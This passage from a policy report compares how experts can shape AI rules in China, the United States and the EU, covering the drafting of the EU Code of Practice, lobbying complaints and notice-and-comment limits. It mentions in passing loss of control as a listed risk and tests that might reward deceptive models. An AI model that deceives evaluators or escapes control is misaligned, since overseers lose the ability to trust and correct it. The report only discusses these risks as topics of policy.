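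Academic safety researchers can offer an American agency cited evidence, which companies mostly leave out of their comments. Tran and colleagues mention a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who valued data and technical recommendations, so this evidence may influence an agency. But a company that cites little in public can still present its evidence in a private meeting.

### The European Code of Practice

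The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Legislators added this category late and left the duties rather vague, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes. The European Commission had a Code of Practice drawn up to fill in the details. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the law. In that respect it resembles TC260's standards more than CAC's rules.

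The Commission's AI Office at first leaned towards drafting the code in private and opened the process only after public and political pressure, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. It invited written contributions and received almost 430. It then chose thirteen independent experts to chair four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, identifying systemic risks, technical measures against those risks, and company governance. Nearly 1,000 people attended the first online meeting on 30 September 2024, more than two-thirds of them academics or individual experts.

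The chairs and vice-chairs drafted the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and participants responded to the drafts. The first draft came out on 14 November 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The working groups met the following week, when participants could speak, question the chairs and answer polls. The European Commission reported that they also sent 354 written responses. After a second draft, the chairs released a third on 11 March 2025 and gave participants until 30 March to respond. The Commission published the final code on 10 July, about two months later than planned.

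The safety researcher Yoshua Bengio helped lead the drafting under his own name, as chair of the group on technical measures. The final code lists loss of control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must assess. Bengio's nearest Chinese counterpart is Zhou Bowen, who chairs TC260's working group on AI safety, but that group has not yet finished a standard on loss of control.

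Companies had access that other participants lacked, because the AI Office held separate workshops for model providers. The first was on 23 October 2024, before any draft existed. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, argued in *Coded for Privileged Access* that large technology companies had used such advantages to weaken the code. Its evidence came from interviews with insiders and from lobbying papers, including a confidential one in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Euronews (2025) reported that the American government's mission to the EU also sent a letter opposing the code.

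Members of the European Parliament also objected, writing to the Commission in March 2025 that the drafts weakened the law they had passed, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). The European Writers' Council, which took part in the process, called the procedures flawed. In June, campaigners prepared a complaint to the EU's Ombudsman alleging that consultancies hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest, according to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025). Later that month, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end.

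Most of these critics wanted a stricter code and had a reason to blame lobbying for what they disliked. Provider workshops also make practical sense, since providers have to carry out the measures. Meta refused to sign the final version, so it evidently didn't get everything it wanted. But the complaints about access are hard to dismiss. The separate workshops were official, several kinds of participants raised the same objection, and in a process with a thousand people, a private meeting with the drafters was far more useful than a seat in a working group.

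### The three procedures compared

The Chinese entry in the table is the 2023 generative AI rule. That rule is binding, as are rules made under the American procedure, while the European code is voluntary.

| | China: generative AI rule | United States: rule under section 553 | EU: Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may speak | Anyone; CAC also consults experts it chooses | Anyone | Anyone at the start, then about 1,000 participants |
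| When | The public had 30 days after the draft; chosen experts can advise earlier | After the proposal; private meetings can take place earlier | Before the first draft and after each draft |
| Are comments public? | No | Generally yes | The drafts were public; participants sent feedback through a separate platform or survey |
| Are reasons owed? | Only inside the government | Yes, for significant comments | No duty to answer each comment, though the chairs explained their drafts |
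| Can anyone sue? | No, but anyone can ask the State Council to review a conflict with a higher law | Yes, if the rule harms them | Difficult, because the code is voluntary |
| Time from first public draft to final text | 3 months | Varies; 18 months for a car safety rule proposed in 2001 | 8 months |

The right to sue makes the biggest practical difference. Without it, an American agency could treat its duty to respond to comments as paperwork, much as CAC treats its internal summary of comments. But the right to sue is also one reason American rules take so long, because agencies spend months writing explanations that will stand up in court. A test for AI models could be out of date before companies had to use it.

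### American AI policy outside notice-and-comment

Section 553 does not cover all American AI policy, so comparing it with CAC's closed drafting can make American policymaking look more open than it is. The Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to the president, and courts have limited power to review presidential action, as an article in the legal journal Jotwell explains. A president can therefore change AI policy by executive order without publishing a draft or responding to comments. Companies' voluntary promises to the White House and the risk framework from the standards agency NIST also fall outside section 553, though NIST did ask for comments on its drafts.

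The consultation on the 2025 AI Action Plan was large and public but gave no one these rights. The White House asked for ideas in February and had received more than 10,000 comments by mid-March, which it later published. It released the plan in July. Because this was a request for information rather than a proposed rule, commenters had no draft to criticise, and the White House had no duty to explain which ideas it had rejected. A researcher who proposed tests for deception was in much the same position as one writing to CAC, except that other people could read the proposal.

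Many of the AI dockets Tran and colleagues studied were probably of this kind. The researchers included requests for information as well as proposed rules, and chose dockets that had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. Their figures show who supplies evidence on AI, but not whether those people have the legal protection that commenters on a binding rule have.

Section 553 does not cover laws passed by Congress or a state legislature either, such as California's law on advanced AI. Legislators can hold hearings, but they don't have to reply to witnesses. In *Sidelining the Public* (2026), Bernstein, Staszewski and Wagner conclude that American agencies have stronger duties to engage the public than Congress does, and better-developed ways of doing it. They also warn that presidents, Congress and the courts have been weakening both for about 50 years.

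US agencies sometimes skip the comment period even for binding rules. The law allows this in some circumstances, but critics say the second Trump administration has gone much further. *Access Denied* (Minovi and Choiniere, 2025) reports that six science agencies issued roughly 600 final rules in the administration's first six months and bypassed notice and comment for 182 of them. These rules cover health, safety and the environment in general, so the figure is only weak evidence of how agencies handle AI rules. Commenters can challenge a skipped comment period in court, a remedy Chinese scholars lack.

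State agencies may offer AI experts better opportunities, because every American state has its own version of the Administrative Procedure Act. California's privacy regulator used the state's procedure to write rules on automated decision-making. It proposed them in November 2024, narrowed them considerably in May 2025, took more comments and finished that September. The rules took effect in January 2026. Businesses had complained about the cost of the first version, and Governor Gavin Newsom had also urged the regulator to narrow it. As with the Chinese ministries in 2023, public critics and a powerful official wanted the same change, so their effects are hard to separate.

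China and Europe write technical standards in similar ways. Companies and state institutes write most of China's standards. In Europe, the bodies writing standards for the AI Act are heavily skewed towards the technology industry and work behind closed doors, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025). In either place, a safety researcher who wants to write a test has to join a committee full of company engineers.

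### Early private access or late public access

Experts who have the choice would have good reasons to advise officials privately before a draft rather than comment publicly afterwards. Yackee's *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (2011) is the most direct study of this question. It followed 133 interested parties through 19 rulemakings at seven American transport agencies, using government documents and a telephone survey. It found that off-the-record conversations before the proposal sometimes influenced what agencies did, even after allowing for more formal participation.

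Yackee's explanation would apply equally to CAC. While officials are drafting, they lack technical data and don't know who will object or what will go wrong in practice. In a conversation, an expert can supply both kinds of information, hear the officials' doubts and come back with more evidence. Later debate is about the draft that resulted. American courts add to the advantage of advising early, because they may reject a final rule that strays too far from the proposal. An expert who waits for the comment period to raise a completely new idea may therefore be too late, even if the agency likes the idea.

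The study also found suggestive evidence that private lobbying helped block some proposals. Tracing clauses in finished Chinese rules can't reveal this kind of influence.

But the study has limits. Every rule in it began with a public notice that the agency was considering regulation, so outsiders knew whom to call, whereas Chinese experts often don't. Nobody had recorded the conversations, so Yackee had to ask the participants about them, much as Sheehan had to ask CAC's advisers.

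Public comment is most useful to experts whom officials don't know. They can comment without an invitation, and because they see the actual text, they can point out that a particular test won't work. In the United States, they can also read and rebut what companies have submitted. An American agency that ignores a serious public warning risks having a court strike down its rule, but a regulator can ignore a private adviser's warning without consequences. CAC's comment periods also let anyone comment on a published draft, but commenters can't read companies' submissions, and CAC doesn't put its rule at risk by ignoring them.

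Early access probably gives a technical expert more influence than a late comment does, in both China and the United States. The difference is larger in China, because a late comment there has no legal force. A safety researcher who found that a proposed test rewarded deceptive models could still do a lot of good by reporting it during the comment period, and in the United States would have a decent chance of at least forcing the agency to discuss the problem.

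Advisers consulted early are harder to hold accountable, because nobody outside can check what they said, correct their errors or find out whether they were also working for a company. American agencies have to file in the docket material they receive after proposing a rule, but most earlier contacts stay hidden. The legal scholar Peter Strauss warned in 1975 that such consultations could "cheapen the ostensibly public procedures" by encouraging people to settle everything in advance. In China, many of the advisers on the recommendation algorithm rule are still anonymous, so the public can't hold them responsible for the clause on delivery riders or for its lack of fines.

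Public procedures can fail too, because people with money learn to use them. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research finding that individuals tend to send mass comments with little new information, while organised interests submit enormous ones that seem intended to prepare for a lawsuit or to "pack the record". In 2017, one proceeding on internet regulation drew about 25 million comments, many from organised campaigns. A careful technical paper can get lost among that many comments, and a small safety group can't afford to sue every time an agency gives it a poor answer.

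The European code came closest to combining the two kinds of access. Experts wrote the text from the beginning, but their names were public and anyone could read three drafts before the final version. Companies still got private meetings, but the published drafts let members of parliament and campaigners see provisions weaken and complain while the chairs could still change them. CAC published only one draft of the generative AI rule, so critics didn't learn what had changed until the rule was final.

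In a study of one American state, which Yackee describes in her review, the most successful interest groups had the resources to both talk to officials privately and send formal comments. Large Chinese companies can already do both, and Concordia AI can now do so for standards as a member of TC260's working group. A researcher at a provincial university who finds a flaw in the same standard can only send a comment during the comment period.
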